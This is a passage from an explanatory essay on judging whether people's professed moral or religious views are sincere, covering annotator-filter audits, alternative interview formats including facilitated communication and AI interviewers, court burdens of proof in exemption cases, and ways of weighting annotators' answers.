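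Annotators may reasonably not want an employer to know about their health or religion. An outside organisation could hold this information under random codes. The team would send it the codes of the people the filter removed and get back only totals for each group. Even totals can expose people, though. If the team reports that the filter removed both of a project's Jain annotators, their colleagues may know who failed. The usual precaution is to withhold very small totals, but this would hide some of the groups that most need an audit. Pooling data from several projects reduces this problem and increases statistical power.

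People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose a written-English check removes half of the ten annotators who are both autistic and writing in a second language, and 10 percent of everyone else. If there are 50 other autistic annotators and 200 other second-language writers, the check removes 17 percent of all autistic annotators and 12 percent of all second-language writers. Neither figure would alarm an auditor much, and the EEOC did not require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. It reasoned that a neutral test with no adverse impact on the larger groups is unlikely to have one on a subgroup, but this example shows that it can. Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the team can read all their answers and interview each of them.

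### Datasets that still contain the rejected answers

Outside researchers can rarely do such an audit with existing data. Of the 22 datasets that Fleisig and colleagues considered, 20 were unusable. In four of these, the original researchers had identified spammers, but their answers were no longer available. In three more, the original researchers had removed only one annotator, which is too few to study. Most of the rest did not record who was a spammer.

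The two usable datasets contain too few spammers to divide into groups. Fleisig et al. and Ghafouri et al. each did part of an audit, but neither compared false rejection rates between groups.

Storage is not much of an obstacle to keeping removed annotators' data for an audit. Meta's Community Alignment project removed roughly 350 annotators, and their clicks and written explanations would have taken up very little space.

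## How can people show what they believe without arguing for it?

An interviewer who wants to know what a woman believes about animals can show her particular cases, let her sort pictures, or ask about a choice she has made, instead of asking her to defend her view. These formats could help people who hold a view firmly but explain it badly. Many of these formats involve a helper, though, who can supply the answer without meaning to.

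### One view in two formats

Suppose Ana, who works in a restaurant kitchen, believes people have a duty to animals. When an interviewer asks her why, she says that animals feel things and you just shouldn't treat them like that. He asks whether she eats meat, and she says yes. When he asks how that fits with this duty, she says she doesn't know. He would probably mark her explanation as weak and her conduct as inconsistent.

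Then he shuffles ten cards and asks her to sort them into "wrong", "not wrong" and "not sure". Here are her answers, with similar cases side by side:

| Case | Answer | Similar case | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling a lobster alive | Wrong | Killing a lobster instantly, then boiling it | Not wrong |
| Catching rats in glue traps | Wrong | Catching rats in traps that kill at once | Not wrong |
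| Keeping hens in tiny cages | Wrong | Keeping hens in a field, then eating them | Not wrong |
| Wounding a deer for sport | Wrong | Shooting a deer dead for food | Not wrong |
| Hurting rabbits to test a face cream | Wrong | Hurting rabbits to test a cancer drug | Not sure |

Ana objects to making animals suffer but not to killing them, so eating meat doesn't necessarily contradict her belief. The interviewer had assumed she held a stricter rule, as the Indiana judges did with Eddie Thomas.

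Finally, he asks about a time when this mattered to her. She says that a chef at her last job told her to boil lobsters alive. She refused, and he moved her to washing dishes, which meant she had one fewer shift a week. A former colleague could confirm this.

The cards show Ana's view, but a pretender could sort them sensibly too. Her story is better evidence that she holds the view, if it checks out. The interviewer also chose the cards, so if Ana had thought it wrong to kill insects as well, he would not have found out unless he gave her some blank ones. Sorting leaves out her reasons, and small changes in wording can still affect people's answers, as they did with the PluriHarms annotators. Stories don't suit everyone either, because some people have never faced a choice that would make a good one, and fluent storytellers may gain the advantage that fluent arguers had before.

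### Pictures, plain words and more time

Researchers at the University of Stirling developed Talking Mats, a picture-sorting method for people who have trouble communicating. *TalkingMats as a decision aid to promote involvement in choice and decision-making* describes three sets of symbols: one for topics, one for options within a topic, and one for a scale, such as thumbs up, so-so and thumbs down. The person places each option under the part of the scale that matches how she feels about it.

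*Methods and approaches to facilitate inclusion of the views, perspectives and preferences*, a review of research methods for people with dementia, summarises an early study in which Murphy and colleagues compared Talking Mats with ordinary conversation. With Talking Mats, people with moderate dementia understood better, were more engaged and kept to the subject better, though the sessions often took longer.

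A larger trial was less encouraging. In *Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia*, Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson (2026) randomly assigned 101 people in Sweden to plan their home care with Talking Mats or in the usual way. The two groups felt equally involved and satisfied. Both gave high ratings, which left little room for improvement, and few staff used the mats long enough to become experienced. The trial measured how people felt about the conversation, so Talking Mats might still have made their answers more complete or stable.

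Other changes are simpler, but each has a cost:

| Format | Who it could help | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Easy Read (short sentences, common words, pictures) | People with intellectual disabilities or poor reading | Qualifications, such as "unless there is no other way" |
| Extra time, or written answers | People who pause, panic or need to plan | Spontaneity, and certainty about who wrote the answer |
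| Communication aids, such as a picture board or speaking tablet | People who speak little or not at all | Any idea the board has no symbol for |
| A supporter the person chooses | People who are anxious or need questions rephrased | Independence from the supporter's opinions |
| Answering in one's first language | Migrants and other second-language speakers | Shades of meaning, if someone has to translate |

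Most of the evidence for these changes comes from outside moral interviews. A 2016 review by Sutherland and Isherwood found mixed evidence that Easy Read helps people with intellectual disabilities understand a text. Extra time in school exams tends to raise the scores of students with disabilities more than those of others, but exams, unlike moral interviews, have right answers. On writing, the job-interview study by Norris and colleagues suggests only that judging candidates by transcripts instead of video removes an advantage for non-autistic candidates.

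People's moral judgements can change with the language they use. Albert Costa and colleagues found in 2014 that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. Someone who has to answer an interviewer in a second language may therefore give a different answer as well as a less fluent one.

### When the helper writes the answer

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is pointing to letters. The method spread in the early 1990s, when children who had hardly spoken appeared to write full sentences. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, which defends the method, explains that facilitators were supposed to withdraw physical support as people became more skilled.

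Controlled tests of facilitated communication soon showed that the facilitator was writing, not the disabled person. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) describes a 1993 experiment by Wheeler and colleagues, who used a screen so that they could show the disabled person and the facilitator different pictures. The pair typed the right word only when both had seen the same picture.

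Saloviita and colleagues then tested all 11 children who regularly used the method in two Finnish schools. The pairs of children and facilitators got 81 of 100 items right when the facilitator knew the answer, but only 3 of 190 at least partly right when the facilitator did not. In one task, the child and the facilitator read different words, and the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of 72 answers. When a researcher secretly turned the keyboard face down while the facilitators' eyes were closed, most pairs kept tapping the blank side.

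Some children communicated worse with a facilitator's help than without it. One girl typed "teddy eats honey" almost perfectly on her own but produced nonsense when a facilitator supported her hand.

The facilitators were honest, but researchers think they moved the children's hands unconsciously, much as people move the pointer on a Ouija board. Many were shocked to learn the truth. An answer may therefore not be genuine even when the helper is honest.

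In the Finnish study, children named 83 percent of objects correctly when the facilitator could see the object and 2 percent when the facilitator could not. Defenders of the method reply that tests make disabled people anxious, but anxiety cannot easily explain this gap, because the same children named almost the same objects in the same familiar setting both times. It also doesn't explain why the facilitators' words kept appearing.

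The best contrary evidence comes from *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues, 2023), which analysed texts by 17 Italian users and found patterns of wording that belonged to the user as well as the facilitator. But Nicoli and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot show whose thoughts a text expresses, which is what a sincerity test must establish.

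In newer versions, such as the rapid prompting method, the helper usually holds a letter board instead of the person's hand. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, looked for controlled tests of who writes the messages and found none that met their criteria. They advise against using these methods until someone has tested them. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* quotes the psychologist Vikram Jaswal, who thinks the review's criteria were too narrow because they excluded eye-tracking. He argues that his 2020 eye-tracking study shows users were spelling their own thoughts. But a user's eyes could be following cues from the person holding the board, so a hidden-picture test would give better evidence of who is writing.

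None of this is a reason to distrust people who use a picture board or keyboard without such help. PhillyVoice's *MAHA's treatments for autism* (2026) points out that some aids of this kind have been validated.

### Questions the helper cannot answer

A court that relied on a facilitated statement about vaccines could end up judging the facilitator's conscience. In a survey or a preference dataset, a facilitator who helped 11 people might in effect answer 12 times, once for themselves and once for each person they helped.

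A tester can first check the method with facts, by showing the person a picture the helper has not seen. Beliefs are harder to check because the tester has no list of right answers, but he can still hide the question from the helper. Suppose he plays each of Ana's ten cases through her headphones in random order, and she points to "wrong" or "not wrong" while a helper steadies her arm. The helper cannot steer her towards a particular view without knowing which case she has heard.

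Another helper could repeat the session a week later, changing the order of the cases and the positions of the two answers. If Ana were pointing at random, all ten answers would match only about once in 1,000 attempts (1/2¹⁰), so if they do all match, they are almost certainly hers.

A person who fails such a test may still have moral views that it did not reveal, so the tester should try another format instead of calling the person insincere.

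### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer chooses the questions and often writes up the answers. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested an early version of such an interviewer with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked what an AI system should consider when answering a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. If participants replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect. If they got stuck, it asked for a story from their own lives or about someone they admired.

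The chatbot then wrote an editable "values card", a short description of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. Of the participants, 97 percent ended up with a card, and 89 percent felt well represented by the process. This is encouraging for people who would struggle to write a moral argument alone.

The method may suit moral outliers less well. Someone who began with "abortion is murder" might end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience. That person may care about this too, but it is a different view. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to get past slogans, which they thought divided people and gave an AI system little guidance, but some people actually believe the absolute claim.

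They also argue that a values card is harder to fake than a slogan, because people learn what to pay attention to by living according to a value. That is plausible, but an AI that writes the card can fill in details that a pretender lacks.

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested whether an AI interview changes people's judgements. They asked 104 annotators to rate the harmfulness of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before rating, 60 of them read about a local dispute and answered roughly five questions from an AI about their own lives. The AI turned their answers into a first-person story, which they could reread as they worked. The other 44 started rating immediately.

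The interviewed annotators rated the posts as more harmful than the other group did, 3.12 compared with 2.78 on a five-point scale, and their ratings of each post varied more. In a sample of written reasons, 51 percent of theirs drew on the annotator's own experience or knowledge of how such language is used, compared with 21 percent of the other group's.

Munir and colleagues take the wider spread as evidence that the interview brought out people's own perspectives instead of pushing everyone towards one answer. That may be right, but the ratings would also spread out if the interview pushed only some annotators. Agreement even rose slightly on immigration, the topic with the most annotators. When the researchers compared 12 of the stories with the conversations they were based on, they found at least one unsupported change in 5 of them. An annotator who rereads a story like that may be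 relying on the AI's changes instead of what she said about her life.

### Does AI rewording make views more alike?

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political questions. An AI then wrote a version from each person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing an AI had been involved.

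With AI help, the writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme (by 4.5). They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. Perceived confidence rose most for writers who had seemed unsure. Some of that gain is probably regression to the mean, since a paragraph with an unusually low rating will tend to be rated higher next time. But the range of perceived confidence also narrowed, which regression to the mean would not explain.

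These results are about how readers see people, so they do not prove that the writers' beliefs changed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI help made people's writing more alike and also influenced the views they expressed. It also cites research suggesting that students who struggle with writing are more likely to adopt AI text wholesale. People who are likely to fail an articulacy test may therefore also be more likely to submit an AI's words.

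AI rewording could still help them pass. Readers in the British study thought the AI-assisted writers were better educated and more likely to be native English speakers. But AI would improve a pretender's explanation too, so a tester would learn less from anyone's explanation.

Asking people to approve the AI's version of their text is a weak safeguard. Writers edited that version only 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, although most disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. Warning them about the distortion made no reliable difference, and telling the AI to preserve their position did not clearly help. When Röttger and colleagues used software to choose the draft predicted to best match the writer's position, the exaggeration fell by about half, but people liked the drafts less.

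A better check is whether people reject the wrong text. If 89 percent of people approve of their own values card but 70 percent would also approve of a stranger's, their approval means little. *AI and My Values* (2026) used a similar check, in which participants compared unlabelled profiles of their values, including contrary versions, before learning which came from the AI. An interviewer can also save the person's original words next to the AI's summary, and later ask the person to judge new cases without help. If Ana's card wrongly says she objects to all killing, her answer about the deer will expose the mistake.

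### Can answers from different formats be compared?

If one person sorts cards and another defends a principle in an interview, a difference between their answers might come from the format. This is a serious problem for anyone who combines many people's views. Talking Mats makes it worse because its content varies from one conversation to another, and *Appraising the quality of tools used to record patient-reported outcomes* notes that nobody has validated it as a standard measure for a specific group. A survey team would have to give everyone the same core cards.

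Asking everyone the same questions in the same format can still produce answers that are not comparable, because an interview measures both what people believe and how well they talk.

A team can measure the effect of format by giving some people both formats in random order. Röttger and colleagues could isolate the effect of AI help because each writer produced one paragraph with it and one without. Munir and colleagues compared different people, so they could not see how the interview changed any one person's ratings.

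The team should also repeat each format, because people's answers vary even when the format stays the same. Suppose that scores for concern about animals have a correlation of 0.8 when people sort cards twice, 0.8 when they do two interviews, and 0.72 between cards and interviews. Statisticians correct for the ordinary variation like this:

corrected correlation = 0.72 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.9

The two formats would then be measuring nearly the same thing. If the correlation between them were only 0.4, the corrected figure would be 0.5, and the team should not combine the scores. A high correlation is not enough to justify combining them, because everyone might still score ten points higher on the cards. The team can subtract a constant difference, but it should first check that the difference is similar in each group, as it would check a single question for differential item functioning.

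People who cannot do an interview at all cannot take part in this comparison. The team can include people who find interviews hard but possible, and check whether the gap between formats is larger for those who find them harder. The team will have to assume that this pattern extends to people who can only sort pictures.

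## Who should have to prove sincerity or insincerity?

Some people will leave a tester with thin evidence however carefully she chooses the format, so she needs a rule for deciding their cases. Lawyers call this the burden of proof, a term that covers who must produce evidence first, how strong it must be, and who loses if there is none. A rule can favour the claimant on one of these points and the tester on another. For instance, an employer might have to accept any request it has no reason to doubt, but be free to demand a great deal of proof once it finds a reason.

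### How sure should a tester be before rejecting someone?

Suppose that, after looking at all the evidence, a tester thinks there is a probability q that a professed view is insincere. Let L_r be the loss from rejecting a sincere view, and L_a the loss from accepting an insincere one. If she rejects the view, she is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is (1 − q) × L_r. If she accepts it, the expected loss is q × L_a. Rejecting does less harm than accepting when:

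q × L_a > (1 − q) × L_r

This rearranges to:

q > L_r ÷ (L_r + L_a)

If wrongly rejecting a sincere view is four times as bad as wrongly accepting an insincere one, an evaluator should reject a view only if she is more than 80 percent sure that it is insincere. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which matches the usual standard in American civil cases.

The survey firm in the earlier example should not have rejected anyone. Only 47 percent of the people who failed its filter in group A and 23 percent in group B were insincere, so neither group met even the 50 percent threshold. When the draft board used the same filter on 30 true objectors and 70 pretenders, about 56 of the 59 men who failed, or 95 percent, were pretenders. That is enough to refuse them under either threshold.

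The formula also applies when there is no evidence. Before any test, a man in that draft pool has a 70 percent chance of being a pretender. A board should excuse him if its threshold is 80 percent and refuse him if it is 50 percent.

A presumption of sincerity restricts the tester more than the formula does, because she needs specific evidence about a person before refusing him. Suppose 85 percent of applicants were pretending. Under the formula, a board with an 80 percent threshold should refuse every man about whom it knows nothing else, including the 15 percent who are sincere. Under the presumption, it would have to excuse all of these men, including the pretenders. The formula does less harm overall if the 85 percent comes from a real count. Usually it is a guess, though, and testers are likely to guess badly about views they have never encountered.

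The losses are also partly guesses. A tester who finds a belief silly may assume that violating it would hardly bother the believer, and so set the threshold too low for the people she is most likely to misjudge. An agency can reduce this risk by fixing the ratio in advance for each kind of decision, such as refusing a diet or sending someone to prison, and applying it to every belief.

### Good faith in Canada

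In Syndicat Northcrest v. Amselem, Canada's highest court adopted an undemanding test of sincerity. Moïse Amselem and several other Orthodox Jews owned flats in luxury buildings in Montréal. For the nine-day festival of Succot, they put up small temporary huts, called succahs, on their balconies, where the by-laws prohibited constructions. The co-owners' association offered them a shared succah in the garden. The owners said this would cause them extreme hardship and go against their beliefs, and the association went to court. The trial judge chose between two rabbinical authorities who disagreed about Jewish law, and ruled for the association.

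The Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2004) records that five of the nine judges sided with the residents. The majority held that a court may ask only whether a claimant's belief is in good faith and "neither fictitious nor capricious". Judges can consider whether the testimony is credible and whether the belief fits the claimant's other current practices. They should not require expert opinions or study past practices rigorously, because religious belief changes over time.

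This rule helps recent converts, who have no long record, and people who disagree with their own clergy. South Korean judges, who look for years of evidence, would be harder on both. Three of the Canadian dissenters also wanted to limit inquiries into sincerity, but they would have required claimants to connect their beliefs to a precept of their religion. They thought expert testimony would be useful for showing that connection. Someone who had reached a religious view alone might not be able to show one.

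The majority could use a light sincerity test partly because a mistake would do little harm. They thought a few huts for nine days a year would be only a trivial annoyance to the neighbours. They also left other people's rights to a later stage of the case, so a sincere claimant can still lose.

The Catholic parents in *S.L. v. Commission scolaire des Chênes* (2012) lost even though nobody questioned their sincerity. They objected to a compulsory school course in Quebec that covered various religions. The court held that they also had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the course interfered with their ability to pass on their faith. Their belief that it did was not enough, because otherwise claimants would be deciding their own cases.

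A light sincerity test can also make governments less willing to grant exemptions, because they may fear many false claims. In 2009 the same court let Alberta require a photograph on every driving licence, although members of a Hutterite colony believed that the Bible forbids them to be photographed. Weinrib (2011) argues that Amselem influenced that case, and drafts an exemption for sincere believers.

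### A day off for a Muslim holiday

European judges have allowed employers to ask for more. Vasko Kosteski worked for the state electricity company in Macedonia, where the law gave Muslims paid leave on certain religious holidays. In January 1998 the company cancelled all leave for a week because of a heavy workload. Kosteski stayed away on a Muslim holiday that week and took another off in April. The company fined him both times.

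He said that he was a Muslim who worshipped alone, and that he should not have to prove it. The local courts disbelieved him because his parents were Christian, he had taken Christian holidays, and he had never before been absent on a Muslim holiday. They also mentioned his diet. The country's constitutional court then questioned him and concluded that he did not know Islam's basic tenets or how a person becomes a Muslim.

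In *Kosteski v. the Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Kosteski. It called the idea of a state judging citizens' inner beliefs "abhorrent", but noted that he was claiming a privilege most employees did not have. It held that an employer may require "some level of substantiation" for such a claim, and Kosteski had refused to offer any.

Kosteski argued that tests of religious knowledge would keep uneducated people from joining a religion and let educated people join many. This is a good objection to the constitutional court's questions, but in its reasoning on religious freedom the European court does not address it or say how much evidence would have been enough. Having Christian parents is very weak evidence against a convert's sincerity. It is harder to explain why a man who says he has become a Muslim would not know how one becomes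 a Muslim, although Kosteski denied that anyone had shown his knowledge to be lacking.

The threshold also depends on the penalty. The second fine was 15 percent of his salary for six months, or about 19 working days' pay. If the company had wrongly excused him, it would have lost one day's work. Counting only pay, the losses are 19 to 1, and the threshold is 95 percent. If the company had only withheld the day's wages, the losses would have been about equal and the threshold 50 percent. So an employer with only moderate doubts could reasonably refuse to pay for the day, but should not impose a heavy fine.

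### American employers and vaccine refusals

American employers are supposed to start from the opposite default. Under EEOC guidance issued in January 2021 and still in place in July 2026, they should presume sincerity. They should not doubt an employee because she adopted a practice recently, keeps it only at certain times, or hid it for fear of discrimination when she applied for the job. In one of the guidance's examples, a man named Edward follows an ancient Egyptian religion in a group of fewer than ten people and believes it would be a sin to cover his religious tattoos. His belief can qualify for protection even if nobody else shares it.

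If the employer refuses and the employee sues, the burden of proving sincerity shifts to her. In a recent case, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed an employee named Diaz after denying her a religious exemption from its Covid vaccine policy. Her pastor had refused to sign her exemption letter, and there was evidence that she also had secular objections. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Second Circuit Clarifies Standards for Religious Accommodations in Employment Cases* (2026) reports that an appeals court nevertheless sent her claim to a jury. It held that a person can have religious and secular motives at once, and that "even the most sincere practitioner may stray from time to time". Her pastor's opinion did not settle what she believed. The employment lawyers Train and Haigh conclude from the same ruling that an employee still has a burden to meet, though a minimal one.

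Another appeals court revived the claim of a worker at Essity who had decided for herself that her body was a temple. According to ReligiousLiberty.TV's *Fourth Circuit Reinstates Religious Discrimination Claim Over COVID-19 Vaccine Mandate* (2026), the dissent warned that the ruling would lead to limitless exemptions at work. But Andrew Perry, the Iowa nursing student, professed the same belief and lost, largely because of his email. A court can protect an unusual belief and still reject a claimant when there is good evidence against him.

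Employees sometimes lose these appeals. The Employer Handbook's *A Religious Accommodation Claim Requires More Than a Request and a Denial* describes a case in which an appeals court overturned a court officer's partial pretrial win because she still had to show that she needed a religious accommodation.

An employee can also lose even when nobody finds her insincere. Detwiler, who worked for an Oregon health system, got an exemption from the vaccine but objected to the weekly nasal tests that her employer required instead. She had prayed about the tests and also cited medical research. The judges called her objection secular because it rested on her reading of that research. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to rehear the case, and The Employer Handbook's *If Prayer Isn’t Enough to Support a Religious Exemption Request, What Is?* reports that eight judges dissented. A presumption of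 sincerity would not help a claimant who loses on this ground. If Chapman is right about suspicion creep, some judges may rule on this ground when they privately doubt the claimant's sincerity, but we can't tell whether that happened here.

Employers' incentive to question workers' sincerity depends partly on what other defences they have. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Courts Limit Employers' Scrutiny of Religious Beliefs* reports that employers used to assume workers were sincere and argue about whether an exemption would be a burden. In Groff v. DeJoy (2023), the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win, and legal scholars say employers have scrutinised sincerity more closely since.

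Even a generous rule in court may come too late to help the employee. In August 2021, Valley Health refused an exemption to Rod Jenkins, an emergency room nurse, without explanation. A trial court dismissed his lawsuit. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2026) reports that an appeals court has since found the dismissal was a mistake, but that ruling came more than four years after the refusal and only allowed his claim to continue. The employer's initial presumption probably matters more to most workers than a jury's eventual verdict.

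### Accepting a claim without asking

Some officials do not test sincerity at all. In August 2015, Lindsay Miller, a Pastafarian, asked to wear a spaghetti strainer in her Massachusetts driving licence photo. The staff laughed and refused. Stamegna (2023), in *Religious or Not Religious?*, recounts that the agency gave in that November after a lawyer intervened. The agency explained, "We do not get into the sincerity or the veracity of religious beliefs." Its approach at least took far less effort than Dutch courts spent on Mienke de Wilde's colander, and a strainer in a photo harms hardly anyone.

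Norway took a similar approach before it suspended alternative service, accepting a conscript as a conscientious objector if he signed a form. This spared inarticulate men an interview, and men without a record of activism did not have to prove their sincerity. As in Switzerland, the alternative service itself could deter some false claimants. But a signed form gives officials almost no evidence of how many false claims they have accepted.

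The Kansas law on vaccine exemptions is a harder case because the stakes are higher. Religion Clause explains that federal rules required Powerback Rehabilitation, the employer that challenged the law, to have a vaccine mandate. An exemption there might put patients at risk. But a sincere unvaccinated worker can infect a patient as easily as an insincere one. A sincerity test would protect patients only by reducing the number of exemptions, and it would not reduce it much if most applicants were sincere.

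The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who has to produce evidence first | What is enough | If there is no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, after Amselem | The claimant | Credible testimony of present belief | The claim fails |
| EEOC guidance for employers | The employer | An objective reason for doubt | The employer should accept the request |
| American courts, in employment cases | The employee | Showing that sincerity is more likely than not | The employee loses |
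| Kosteski | The employee | "Some level of substantiation" | The employer may refuse |
| Norway's form and the Kansas statute | Nobody | A signature or a request | The claim succeeds |

### Is the American requirement empty?

Wang argues that sincerity has become an "empty requirement" in American religious freedom cases because courts almost never find a claimant insincere. If nobody ever rebuts the presumption of sincerity, opportunists can use religion to escape any law they dislike, and the public has less reason to trust sincere believers. Wang wants courts and legislatures to take sincerity more seriously.

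Appeals courts found 93 percent of claimants sincere. Wang compares this figure with the share of plaintiffs who meet their burden at trial, which is roughly 60 percent in disability cases and 27 percent in employment discrimination cases. The comparison is weaker than it looks because sincerity is only one element of a religious claim, and the government often concedes it, while the other figures appear to describe success in proving a whole case.

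A high pass rate also doesn't show that a test is empty. If 95 percent of claimants are sincere, a perfect test will pass 95 percent of them. The test would be empty if pretenders passed as often as believers, and to check that, researchers would need to know how many of the people who passed were pretending. Wang's cases also leave out employment claims, which juries sometimes reject, as one jury rejected the Massachusetts hospital compliance officer's claim.

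Other scholars think judges can assess sincerity. Ben Adams and Cynthia Barmore (2014), in *Questioning Sincerity*, wrote that courts competently scrutinise religious beliefs for sincerity. In a 2018 defence of the test, Kara Loewentheil and Elizabeth Reiner Platt agreed that courts are well equipped for this and can do it without improperly judging the beliefs themselves. Wang quotes both pairs and rejects their view, but the disagreement is smaller than it seems, because judges could be good at spotting pretenders and still seldom try to.

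Most of the claimants whom courts called insincere in Wang's study had no lawyer. If judges became more suspicious but kept the same methods, they would probably reject more people like these, including some who were sincere. A safer reform would keep the presumption of sincerity but have governments challenge it whenever they have specific evidence, such as an email like Perry's. That would catch careless pretenders but miss those who were careful to write nothing down.

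### One person with two hundred accounts

Value weighting changes the losses on both sides. A man with a draft exemption has no use for a second one, but an annotator whose view a developer accepts gains a share of influence, and she gains another if she has a second account.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 annotators sincerely say that killing insects is wrong. If the developer wrongly removes one of them, the view's share falls by about 0.1 percentage points. If it wrongly keeps someone who only pretends to agree, the share rises by about as much. The two mistakes distort the result about equally, which on its own suggests removing annotators when the developer is at least 50 percent sure they are insincere, instead of 80 percent. But wrongly removing an annotator also denies her a say, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher than 50 percent.

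But if a filter wrongly discards one objector's answers as careless clicking, it will probably discard many other objectors' answers too, and their view's share could fall from 10 percent to almost nothing. So before applying a filter, a developer should check how it would affect everyone who gives the same answer.

The developer should also have to produce the evidence, because it chose the filter and has the records. Annotators often don't know that the filter has removed them, so they cannot reply. If the developer wants annotators to prove their sincerity, it has to tell them what it doubts and give them time to answer.

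Now suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 annotators object to killing insects, and one of them opens 200 extra accounts and gives the same answer from each. The view's share rises from 5 percent to 250 out of 1,200, or 20.8 percent. All 250 answers are sincere, so a perfect sincerity test would pass them, even though one person has been counted 201 times.

A developer can therefore presume that people are sincere without presuming that each submission comes from a different person. The second presumption is much riskier where accounts are free and influence is valuable. The developer can check it by asking for something such as a verified phone number or payment account, without asking about anyone's beliefs.

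These checks can reject honest people too. Two sisters who share a phone and a bank account may look like one person, and a refugee may have no identity papers, so the developer should offer another way to verify, such as a short video call. Matching text is poor evidence that two accounts belong to the same person, because ten members of a congregation might all paste in a paragraph they believe from their church's website.

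An organisation could also recruit 200 real people who sincerely share its view. Both presumptions would be true, but the sample would no longer represent the population. The developer can limit how many annotators it takes from one source, or invite people at random, without accusing anyone of lying.

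## What could replace a pass-or-fail test?

A tester who worries about false rejections can combine tests, give doubtful answers less weight instead of none, set different standards for different groups, or correct the total afterwards. She can also combine people's views in a way that gives nobody a reason to lie. Nearly all of these options have a drawback, often that more pretenders get through.

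The survey firm's example shows the drawbacks of the first four alternatives. Of 10,000 people, a tenth belong to group B, and 90 percent of each group are sincere. A single test passes 90 percent of sincere people in group A, 70 percent of those in group B, and 20 percent of pretenders in either group. The table shows the share of total influence that goes to group B, which should get 10 percent, and to pretenders, who should get none. Where there are three tests, they are equally accurate and independent.

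| Rule | Group B's share | Pretenders' share |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| One test | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Pass all three tests | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Pass any two of three | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Pass any one of three | 9.8% | 5.2% |
| One test, half weight for those who fail | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| One test, lower cutoff for group B | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| The same, if every pretender claims to be in group B | 10.0% | 5.4% |
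| One test, remaining members of group B reweighted | 10.0% | 2.5% |

### Passing all, some or any

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the formulas for independent tests. The chance of passing all of them is the product of the chances of passing each one. The chance of passing at least one is 1 minus the product of the chances of failing each one.

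If people must pass all three tests, 34.3 percent of sincere people in group B get through (0.7³), compared with 72.9 percent in group A. Fewer than 1 percent of pretenders pass all three. Sincere people in group A are 1.3 times as likely as those in group B to pass one test, but 2.1 times as likely to pass three. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) describes the same effect in hiring, where a small disadvantage at the interview stage compounds with another at the final decision.

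If one pass out of three is enough, 97.3 percent of sincere people in group B get through, but so do 49 percent of pretenders, up from 20 percent with a single test. Requiring two passes out of three looks better than a single test on both counts, since 78.4 percent of sincere people in group B get through and only 10.4 percent of pretenders do.

Real tests are rarely independent, however. A man who explains himself badly may fail an interview, fail to clear up an apparent inconsistency in his conduct, and fail to explain why he couldn't afford a sacrifice. Suppose that 60 percent of the sincere people in group B have a 90 percent chance of passing each test, and the other 40 percent have only a 40 percent chance. The average is still 70 percent, but 91 percent pass at least one of the three tests instead of 97 percent, and 72 percent pass at least two instead of 78 percent. If two passes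 were required, group B's share would be 7.7 percent, worse than with one test.

Under the all-three rule, 46 percent of sincere people in group B now pass instead of 34 percent. But only 6 percent of those who struggle with every test pass.

Pretenders' results are probably related too. If a fifth of them rehearsed well enough to pass everything and the rest failed everything, 20 percent would get through under every rule. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* says repeated medical tests are more likely to be positively correlated than independent, and recommends trying a range of correlations when nobody has measured them. A data team could do the same before choosing a rule.

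A second test therefore helps most when it differs from the first. Someone who fails an interview should be able to sort cards or point to past conduct instead of having another interview. This need not add many tests, because only people who fail the first test need a second. If the tests are independent, the any-one rule would take about 12,700 tests for the 10,000 people, compared with 30,000 if everyone took all three.

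### Graded weights with a floor

A developer can also keep everyone's answers but give less weight to those from people who fail the test. In the example, 57 percent of these people are sincere, so giving their answers no weight is odd. A weight of 0.5 raises group B's share from 8.0 to 9.1 percent but also raises the pretenders' share from 2.5 to 6.6 percent. With a weight of 0.2, group B's share would be 8.5 percent and the pretenders' 4.2 percent.

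A floor, or minimum weight for each person's view, mainly helps by limiting the damage from the worst mistake. If a filter wrongly fails everyone who objects to killing insects, removing them erases their view, while a floor of 0.5 preserves about half of its influence.

Some weighting systems let an annotator's weight fall to zero. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes one that raises her weight by a fixed step whenever she agrees with the weighted consensus and lowers it by the same step whenever she disagrees. If she starts with a weight of 1, the step is 0.05, and she disagrees on 60 percent of items, she loses 0.01 per item on average. After about 100 items she has almost no influence, and she can regain it only by agreeing with the others. This is sensible for sorting groceries into price categories, but on moral questions it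 would silence people for being outliers.

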